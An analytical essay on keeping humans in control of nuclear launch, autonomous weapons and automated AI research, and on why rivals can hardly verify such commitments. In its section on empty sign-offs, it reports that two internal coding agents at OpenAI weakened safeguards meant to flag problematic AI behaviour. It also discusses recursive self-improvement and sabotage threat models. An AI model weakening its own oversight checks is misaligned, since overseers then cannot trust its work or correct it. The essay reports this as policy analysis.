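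In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, where they help interpret large streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes this in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that faster processing could leave people too little time to oversee decisions, or the plans behind them. The command has promised that AI will stay subordinate to people, but the 2024 sentence does not cover interpreting data, which is a separate task from launching missiles.

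### Is a human in the loop enough?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve a specified decision before it takes effect. Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that a promise to keep a human in the loop may provide "little more than an illusion of safety". People under pressure may trust a machine too much, a tendency known as automation bias, or they may distrust it and hesitate when they need to act.

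Saltini and Pan would limit the chance of an accidental launch instead, perhaps to 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers would combine the chances of separate failures, as they do for nuclear power plants. Suppose, for illustration, that a system produces false evidence of an attack once a year. Backup systems miss the error one time in 100, the operators miss it one time in 1,000, and leaders act on what reaches them one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the yearly risk is

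1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million.

If the operators come to trust the system and miss half of its errors, the risk becomes

1/100 × 1/2 × 1/100 = 1 in 20,000.

That is 500 times higher, although every person is still in place.

The criticism is sound, but the proposed replacement would make a poor line between rivals. Each government would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, in a system that its rival keeps secret. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had the same problem, though there was far more to measure. Saltini and Pan accept that nobody may be able to calculate the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be useful because it would expose the weakness of simple promises. A government can try this with its own systems, for its own safety, and still keep the cruder promise to its rival.

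### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union had already divided a launch decision between people and machines. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so engineers built a system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on accounts from people who worked on it.

In a crisis, Soviet leaders could switch Perimeter on. The system then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether its links to the military high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it.

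Perimeter would probably have complied with the Biden–Xi sentence, because leaders chose to switch it on and officers chose whether to fire. But a machine determined whether the officers received that power, and they would have had little evidence beyond what the machine gave them. If they had no right to refuse, they would be a slow component of an automatic system. So even the nuclear line, which sounds absolute, can be approached gradually.

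The system may also have made war less likely in one respect. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later argued that leaders sure of retaliating did not need to launch on a doubtful warning and could wait to see whether anything exploded. A ban on all delegation would have removed that reason to wait.

### The proposals from Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published separate proposals in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes both proposals.

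Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. Sisson argues that only people should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

This would extend the 2024 line to an act that could provoke a nuclear launch without ordering one. If hackers disabled part of China's warning network, Chinese leaders might think an American strike was coming and they had minutes to respond. They would struggle to tell whether Washington had ordered the attack or an AI system had exceeded its instructions.

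It would be hard to say who "started" such an attack. A person might approve a campaign against a country's military networks, and a week later an AI agent might discover that one of them carries nuclear warnings, a target the person never considered. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody at OpenAI had even told them to attack it. A better rule would therefore require a person to approve each protected target, and would hold the government responsible if its system attacked one without approval.

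That rule would need a list of protected targets. Neither government would want to tell the other which cables and servers carry its nuclear orders, and some of them also carry ordinary military traffic. Hospitals and power stations are easier to name, but an army may regard an enemy's power grid as a legitimate target.

Jiang also worries that the two countries could use the same words to justify different things, so he wants them to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". The dialogue has had trouble with vocabulary before. According to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American and Chinese teams each compiled a glossary to understand what the other meant.

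He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so one government can tell the other that an attack was accidental or under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questions how useful the existing crisis line is. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak before the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in seconds, before anyone answered the call.

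Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Baptista and Chen wrote. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to later that month resembles the hotline, but Lonergan notes that the September agreements included no means of enforcement or verification. She regards them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make each side more transparent to the other.

### Weapons that select their own targets

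The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons have existed for decades. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service on warships around 1980, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Israel's Harpy, a drone from about a decade later, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar that switches on.

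Navies have a good reason to let some ship defences fire without a person approving each shot. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and first appears 20 kilometres away will hit a ship in less than 30 seconds. A crew that had to study and approve every shot could lose the ship. A ban on all autonomous weapons would forbid such defences, so negotiators need to decide which weapons to cover, which they do not need to do for nuclear launch.

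Newer weapons approach the line in small steps. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers in Ukraine and Russia have built drones that can finish an attack on their own after the pilot has picked a target. If the software takes over for the last 500 metres, the pilot has clearly made the decision. Engineers can extend that to five kilometres, but then the target may move behind a school or surrender before the drone arrives. They can then let the pilot mark a type of vehicle instead of a particular one, and later an area where the drone will look for that type, without any single software update taking the pilot out of the decision.

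American policy does not require a person to approve each target. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some kinds from this review, including operator-supervised defences like Phalanx. Because the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, the Pentagon can change it. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on Congress to put limits into the annual defence bill instead.

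### The United Nations talks and "meaningful human control"

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on inhumane weapons. The talks run by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly, which votes by majority, supported further talks by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. But the Assembly cannot bind the countries that build the weapons, and treaty negotiations have not begun. In the summer of 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute urged the US and China to talk directly, according to *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026).

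Much of the debate is about the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Its supporters generally mean that a person should understand the weapon, know enough about the target and its surroundings, and be able to stop the attack. American officials have preferred "human judgment", which a commander can exercise earlier.

Suppose a commander sends a missile to search a square of sea, ten kilometres on each side, for one hour and sink any warship it finds. The commander has chosen the weapon, the place, the time and the kind of target. Under the American wording, those choices could reflect an appropriate level of judgement. A supporter of meaningful control could object that nobody sees the ship before the missile hits it, and that it might be a neutral country's ship or a hospital ship.

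China supports human control in general terms. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control. But in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China described the weapons it was concerned about very narrowly, as ones that would operate without human control throughout their task and that nobody could stop once they had started. An army could avoid that description by adding an off switch, even if nobody ever had time to use it. This worries Jiang, because China and the United States can both promise human control and still build almost anything they already planned to build.

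The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a clearer division. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and regulate the rest. The ban on targeting people would allow a gun that shoots down missiles and forbid a drone that attacks soldiers, without anyone having to decide how much human control is meaningful. This ban has gaps, because tanks and trucks have people inside, and developers could retrain a program that recognises trucks to recognise soldiers. Still, it depends on what the weapon attacks, which outsiders can sometimes see, rather than on what an operator was thinking.

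### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. By early 2026 it wanted its AI suppliers to permit every lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that weapons that operate without human involvement might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon's spokesman said that the department did not want to use AI for such weapons either. The company and the department disagreed about whether a supplier could forbid that use.

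On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic went to court in March, and the early rulings were mixed.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order. Its published terms bar the military from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That restriction is only as strict as the rules it refers to, and the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each target. Anthropic's exception was a much brighter line because it had no such condition.

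It was also harder to keep, because a supplier cannot monitor a classified military network as it monitors its commercial service, and a customer that dislikes a restriction can buy from someone else. The dispute gave foreign governments an unusual look at what American military contracts permit, but it did not show them what American forces do.

### Approval in seconds

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet. A person had approved the shot, but relied on the machine's classification and had only about a minute to decide.

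In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The magazine's sources said the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently.

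An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target a program recommends could approve 180 an hour. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, about 18 of those would be mistakes. To catch them, the officer would need evidence that the program lacked or misread, and 20 seconds is seldom enough to look for it. If the officer approves every recommendation, removing the officer would change who is to blame but not which targets are attacked.

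More time would not always help. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), two AI experts argue that a final approval comes too late, because by then the machine may have assembled the picture of the battlefield and discarded most of the options. They propose building human choices into earlier stages. That could improve control, but it would replace one visible approval with many small influences that no treaty could easily list.

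An army can test whether its officers catch errors in the targets they are asked to approve. Airport security services test their staff in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures they examine. A military could insert known errors into the targets it sends for approval and count how many the officers reject. If they reject almost none, the approval is a formality. An army could use the result to measure the quality of its own control, but a rival would have no reason to believe it.

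### Why a rival can hardly check

A drone that waits for human approval before using force may look identical to one that does not. The difference can be a software setting, which a commander could change on the first day of a war. To check that setting, foreign inspectors would have to see code that also reveals how to defeat the weapon. They would then need to know that nobody had changed the setting after they left.

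A government could show its rival a log in which an officer approved every strike, but this would not prove that a human made the decisions. A program can press a button as easily as a person can, and a log does not show what the officer considered. The results of a strike also give little evidence of human approval. In September 2026 China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Satellite images of the damage from such strikes would not show whether a person had approved them.

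Nuclear command is even more secret. Perimeter had been in service for about eight years before the American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993. If a government replaced the officers in such a bunker with software today, its rivals might not find out for decades, or until the system was used. Saltini and Pan conclude that there is "no simple way to verify these commitments", even if every nuclear state made them.

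### Reasons to keep the line without inspection

Governments usually want a treaty verified because they fear the other side will gain by cheating. But a government would gain little by letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. Its leaders would give up their most important power and risk a faulty sensor starting a war that destroys their own country. The United States and China therefore each have reason to keep people in charge of their own missiles, whatever the other does.

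The mistakes people make with machines are also a danger to both countries. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) argues that neither can assume its own officers are immune to automation bias, and that this gives both a reason to cooperate. Bessent made a similar point after Shenzhen when he said human involvement in major operations had "nothing to do with competition".

A public promise of human control can help even if nobody verifies compliance. An officer who thinks a new warning system leaves too little room for judgement can cite the president's promise, and so can a legislator who controls the system's budget. After an accident, a government that has long insisted on human control will find it somewhat easier to persuade a rival that no person ordered the attack, which may matter a good deal when both have only minutes to decide what to do.

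The reasons to keep humans in control of a launch are weakest for a state that doubts it could retaliate after a surprise attack, as Soviet leaders did when they built Perimeter. Shanahan warns that AI could spread that doubt, because a system that reliably tracked submarines and mobile missile launchers would threaten the weapons that states expect to survive a first strike. A government that fears losing those weapons has more reason to launch quickly and to automate part of the process. Helping a rival stay confident that its submarines would survive might therefore do more to keep humans in control than another joint statement.

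Battlefield incentives mostly favour automation. An army that requires a pilot's approval for each strike loses its drones when the enemy jams the signal, whereas drones that need no approval can keep operating. Each side can expect the other to recognise this advantage, and neither can tell whether the other has refrained from automating. A promise of human control over every strike would therefore be much harder to keep than the promise Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons.

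## Removing humans from AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to write the code and run the experiments behind the next generation of models. Some scientists want a line forbidding AI systems from building their successors without human direction. Like a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons, it would leave a decision to humans. But unlike a launch, which is one decision, building a model involves many thousands, and companies are already handing a growing share of them to AI.

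### Why automated research might be a difference in kind

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities (recounted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People now call this process recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says the company has not reached that point.

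According to Fortune (2026), the main fear is that work on alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions and values) would not keep up with the systems' other abilities. Anthropic adds that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound as each model builds the next. But automated research might also discover alignment methods that people have missed, so a ban could have a downside even for those who worry most about safety.

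People limit the speed of research because some steps have to wait for them. Let h be the share of the original working time that goes on steps only people can do, and suppose AI does everything else s times faster. If the steps follow one another, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

By Amdahl's law, the share of the work that people keep limits how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose AI does its part 100 times faster. The project then runs about 5 times faster if people keep 20% of the work, 17 times faster if they keep 5%, and 50 times faster if they keep 1%. With nobody involved, it runs 100 times faster.

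On these numbers, removing the last 1% of human work doubles the speed, but cutting the human share from 5% to 1% had already tripled it, so speed alone gives no clean break at zero. A better reason to see a difference in kind is that research without humans can continue even if nobody understands it. As long as a person has to choose the experiments, somebody must follow the work to some extent or it stops. Once AI systems make all the choices, Anthropic expects the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods to set the pace.

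### From the Beijing statement to a threat of sabotage

The Beijing statement's clause on self-improvement is stricter than it looks, because it requires people to help as well as approve. A model that can do all the work alone breaches the clause even if a person approves each new version. A company could also breach it just by training a model good enough at research.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. For example, it is unclear whether Claude would be improving itself if it wrote training code for a model with a quite different design. The Beijing clause mostly avoids this problem because it covers any equally capable new system.

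In March 2025, three Americans proposed defending a similar line by force. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the United States and China each hold back from AI projects that could upset the balance of power because each expects the other to sabotage them. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

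MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that the MAIM paper does not precisely define which projects would trigger an attack. Hendrycks later gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example in a post on X. He expected that such a project would take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

The trigger in that example depends on the word "fully". A laboratory where one person sets the goals each Monday and agents do everything else has not fully automated its research. MIRI calls the general problem "salami slicing", or advancing in steps so small that none clearly justifies a response. It also thinks the trigger comes dangerously late, because once a rival has deployed AI systems that can carry out the whole process, there may be little time to identify them and act.

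Setting the trigger earlier, at the abilities that would make automated research possible, creates other difficulties. A company that builds a better programming model has probably also built a better AI researcher, even if it did not intend to. Developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge these abilities from a distance.

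Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined government. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have affected. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both countries continued their projects more slowly.

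MIRI's criticism of the trigger is convincing, and its example of Taiwan helps to show why. The United States leaves uncertain how it would respond to a Chinese invasion, but both sides would recognise an invasion. MAIM, by contrast, is fairly explicit about the response but vague about the offence, so a government might suffer an attack over a project it thought was permitted. MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at advanced chip-making or large concentrations of computing power.

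### How OpenAI and Anthropic define the danger

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its "critical" level at a model "capable of recursively self-improving". A model would reach that level either by being a "superhuman research scientist agent" or by producing an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 (about four weeks) and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

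Anthropic's 2025 policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". It uses effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that this measure grew about 35-fold a year for the world's most capable model between early 2018 and early 2024. The company would reach its threshold if it observed or projected two years' worth of such growth in one year, which is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold by Anthropic's rounding.

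These definitions are based on ability or speed, and neither depends on whether a person is in charge. A laboratory could dismiss all its researchers, have its agents continue the work slowly, and stay below both thresholds. Another laboratory could reach Anthropic's threshold, on a literal reading, by buying enough chips to double its pace, even if people still made every decision.

The two companies also disagree about how much speed is dangerous. If we ignore their different baselines, a tripling of the pace would exceed Anthropic's twofold threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Confirming that progress had met OpenAI's threshold would take several months of extremely fast progress, which is a long time to wait before halting.

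### What the 2026 figures count

All three leading American developers published estimates of automation in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave its estimates in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the November report containing OpenAI's estimates, and Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* covered Google DeepMind's estimates in October.

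| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February | The share of its AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
| OpenAI | 46% in October, up from 23% in March | The share of research tasks given to agents that they completed unaided, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours |
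| Google DeepMind | About 88%, reported in October | The share of code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute |

The figures have different denominators, so one laboratory could produce three very different numbers. Suppose a laboratory does 100 equal pieces of work in a month. Its researchers give 60 of them to agents, which complete 30 without help. Twenty of those 30 involve watching training runs for problems and change no code. Each of the other 80 pieces produces one code change, and agents make 10 of those changes without help.

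The laboratory's agents succeed 50% of the time by OpenAI's method. AI led 30% of the work if "led by AI" means that agents finished it alone. People were involved in 70 of 80 code changes, or about 88%. These three results are close to what the three companies reported, although all three results describe the same laboratory. The real companies may still differ a good deal, but readers cannot tell from the published figures which has automated the most.

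OpenAI's percentage could even fall as its agents took over more of the work. If agents finish 30 of 60 tasks, and researchers then add 40 harder tasks of which the agents finish 10, the agents have done more work but their overall success rate has dropped from 50% to 40%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not measure ability alone. The success rate also varies by type of work. OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

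Anthropic's figure comes closest to measuring what people fear, but it relies on Anthropic's own models to judge who "led" a piece of work. If a researcher asks Claude to investigate a crash, rejects its first idea and accepts its second, reasonable raters could disagree about who led. A rival government would also be unlikely to accept a rating made by the model under examination.

Despite these problems, Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures show rapid and gradual movement towards the line. But Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

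### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic and an outside evaluator, METR, have disagreed for much of 2026 about how close Anthropic is to its own threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

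Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that Anthropic reported in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR received a private version of Anthropic's report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

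On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Even people inside the company could plausibly interpret much of the evidence in several ways.

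Part of the difficulty is estimating how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take a rise in staff productivity roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed, which suggests that staff would have to be around 40 times as productive as without AI. Redwood Research puts this multiple at about 5 in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and interprets another group's forecasting model as implying about 8. If researchers worked six times as fast, Redwood would conclude that progress had more than doubled, while Anthropic would conclude that it was still far from doubling.

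On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this, and a forecast gives earlier warning. But a forecast is a poor trigger for an agreement between rivals. A foreign government could not have seen Anthropic's expectations change, and a company could avoid the consequences of crossing the threshold by forecasting more modest progress. Anthropic also had investors to consider. Salvaggio points out that it was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

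### Requiring a person to approve each large training run

According to the Korean forum post *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled Pacing the Frontier. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

One suggestion on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026) is that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else may. This would prevent the best model from building its own replacement at the laboratory that made it. However, the second-place laboratory could use the same model to overtake the first. Companies would also have to agree on a ranking, and one with a stronger unreleased model could avoid the rule by keeping that model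 secret.

Starting a large training run is a more promising candidate for a bright line. The parties could forbid anyone from starting a run above a certain size until a named person had approved it. AI systems could suggest the design, write the code and prepare the data, but they could not start the run themselves.

"Large" is a scope condition, and the parties would have to define it as an amount of computing power. But errors near that threshold would do less harm than under a cap. A company that is unsure whether its run needs approval can get someone to approve it, whereas a company that is unsure whether a cap forbids its run must abandon the run or risk a breach.

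The rule would also disrupt very little at present. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says people still set the company's research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. A promise to keep people in charge of large runs would therefore be easy to make now and become more demanding as the temptation to automate them grew.

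A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing one large run into many small ones, or by extending an approved run indefinitely. The parties could prevent this by limiting how much computing each approval covers. For example, one approval might cover 300,000 chip-days, enough to run 10,000 chips for 30 days. The next 300,000 would need a new approval, even if the company was still training the same model.

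Research that needs little computing is harder to deal with. Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run faster, and the average speedup rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, compared with about 23% for two human researchers. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, which is too little for any sensible threshold for a large run to cover.

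AI systems could therefore make a long series of discoveries between one approved run and the next. The person approving the next run would face a much larger jump in ability, but would at least have a chance to stop it. The parties could also require a minimum interval between approvals. A 90-day interval would limit a company to about four new large models a year, however quickly its agents worked, but the company could still improve existing models with smaller runs.

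### Empty sign-offs

The person who approves a run may understand very little of it. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this exaggerates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read the extra code. Human review has become a bottleneck at the company, and Claude now also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

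By the time a proposal for a training run reaches the named person, AI agents may have chosen the method, written the code, tested it and summarised the results. If the summary is wrong, that person is unlikely to notice. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. An executive who relied on those safeguards when approving a run would have had less protection than they thought.

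Someone approving a training run has more time than an officer checking targets in a war. A run may last for weeks, and a delay of a few days seldom puts anyone in danger. But at $2.50 an hour per chip, 10,000 idle chips cost $600,000 a day, so an executive who wants a week to think must justify spending about $4 million unless the company has other work for the chips.

Personal liability might make people take approval more seriously. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their accounts, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. No chief executive can check every entry, but the risk gives them a reason to employ people who can. The person approving a training run would also need staff, and evidence that did not all come from the model that proposed the run. A company could meet the literal rule without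 such staff or evidence, so the parties would have to choose between a clear rule that permits approval without understanding and a stricter one that requires them to judge how much understanding is enough.

### What an outsider could check about an approval

A company could backdate an approval, so the parties could require it to file each one with an outside body before the run begins.

A large run without a filing would be a breach, but the outside body would still have to find it. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos, partly because the same chips have many ordinary uses. An inspector who sees a busy data centre may not be able to tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

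Evaluators working inside a company could see much more. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could check who approved a run, what evidence that person saw and whether the company had ever refused a run. They might also notice if agents had started a run by themselves.

But other outsiders would depend on what these evaluators could publish. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, yet the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. A Chinese official reading METR's report would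 learn its conclusions but could not check most of the reasons for them, and American officials would probably learn even less about a Chinese company.

The United States and China could instead give a joint body the power to approve large runs. The body would know about every lawful large run, because none could start without its approval. But each government would then have a say in the other's most valuable research, and would have to reveal some of its plans in every application. Neither has shown any sign of accepting that, and the body would still need inspectors to look for runs started without approval.

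## What outsiders can observe of each act

An inspector who checks whether a person approved a training run will also learn something about how the laboratory trains its models. Governments have had the same problem with weapons for a century, which helps explain why they so seldom agree to arms limits.

### Why proof of compliance exposes secrets

A state can usually prove that it is keeping an arms agreement by letting its rival inspect it, but few states do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

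In their account, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what they saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful limits then covered only large warships, which spies could count without permission.

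Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much detection a deal without inspections needs. If we ignore discounting, which matters little over short periods, a state has no reason to arm in secret when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here k is the cost of the secret effort, λ is its chance of success in one period, and G is how much better off the state would be if it succeeded than if it were punished. τ is the probability that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, which the state loses if it is caught cheating.

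Suppose k is 2, λ is 10%, S is 20 and G is 100. The right side is then 8, and the deal holds if τ is at least one third. If G doubles to 200, τ must be at least 89%. If G is 250, the right side is 23, and the left side cannot exceed 20 even if the rival detects every attempt. A state that expects a decisive lead from AI may therefore cheat however good the monitoring is. Daley makes a similar point about joining an agreement, arguing that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to warn its rival.

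Inspections raise τ, but they also give the monitoring state information it could use in a war. If they reveal too much, that state may do better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned.

### Telling forbidden activity from permitted activity

The trade-off between inspection and secrecy is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. They asked how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely each technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike. If the technology is also widely used, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

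In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets launched from well-known pads, so the United States could tell them apart and stopped demanding inspections. Satellites became harder to classify over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

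Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widely integrated. They place cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology there, and expect AI to join them. For such technologies they suggest limiting behaviour instead of capability, which is the main idea behind act-based lines. They concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

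Limiting behaviour helps with verification only when the behaviour has effects that reveal it. Publishing weights has such effects, because an open download cannot be mistaken for anything else and anyone can check it without entering a laboratory. The other acts are harder to verify from outside. A laboratory that gives an agent internet access uses the same computers and cables as one that does not, and an air strike leaves the same crater whether or not an officer approved it.

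### Who decides how much checking is enough

In the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States wanted proven inspections before it would accept any limits. Thomas Schelling and like-minded strategists later argued for a lower standard. They considered monitoring "adequate" if it could deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time to prevent damage to national security (Gallagher 2019, *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*).

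The American negotiator Paul Nitze used a similar test in the 1980s. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, Secretary of State James Baker then added that the United States should be able to detect patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk. In adding this, Baker made a political choice about how much doubt to accept.

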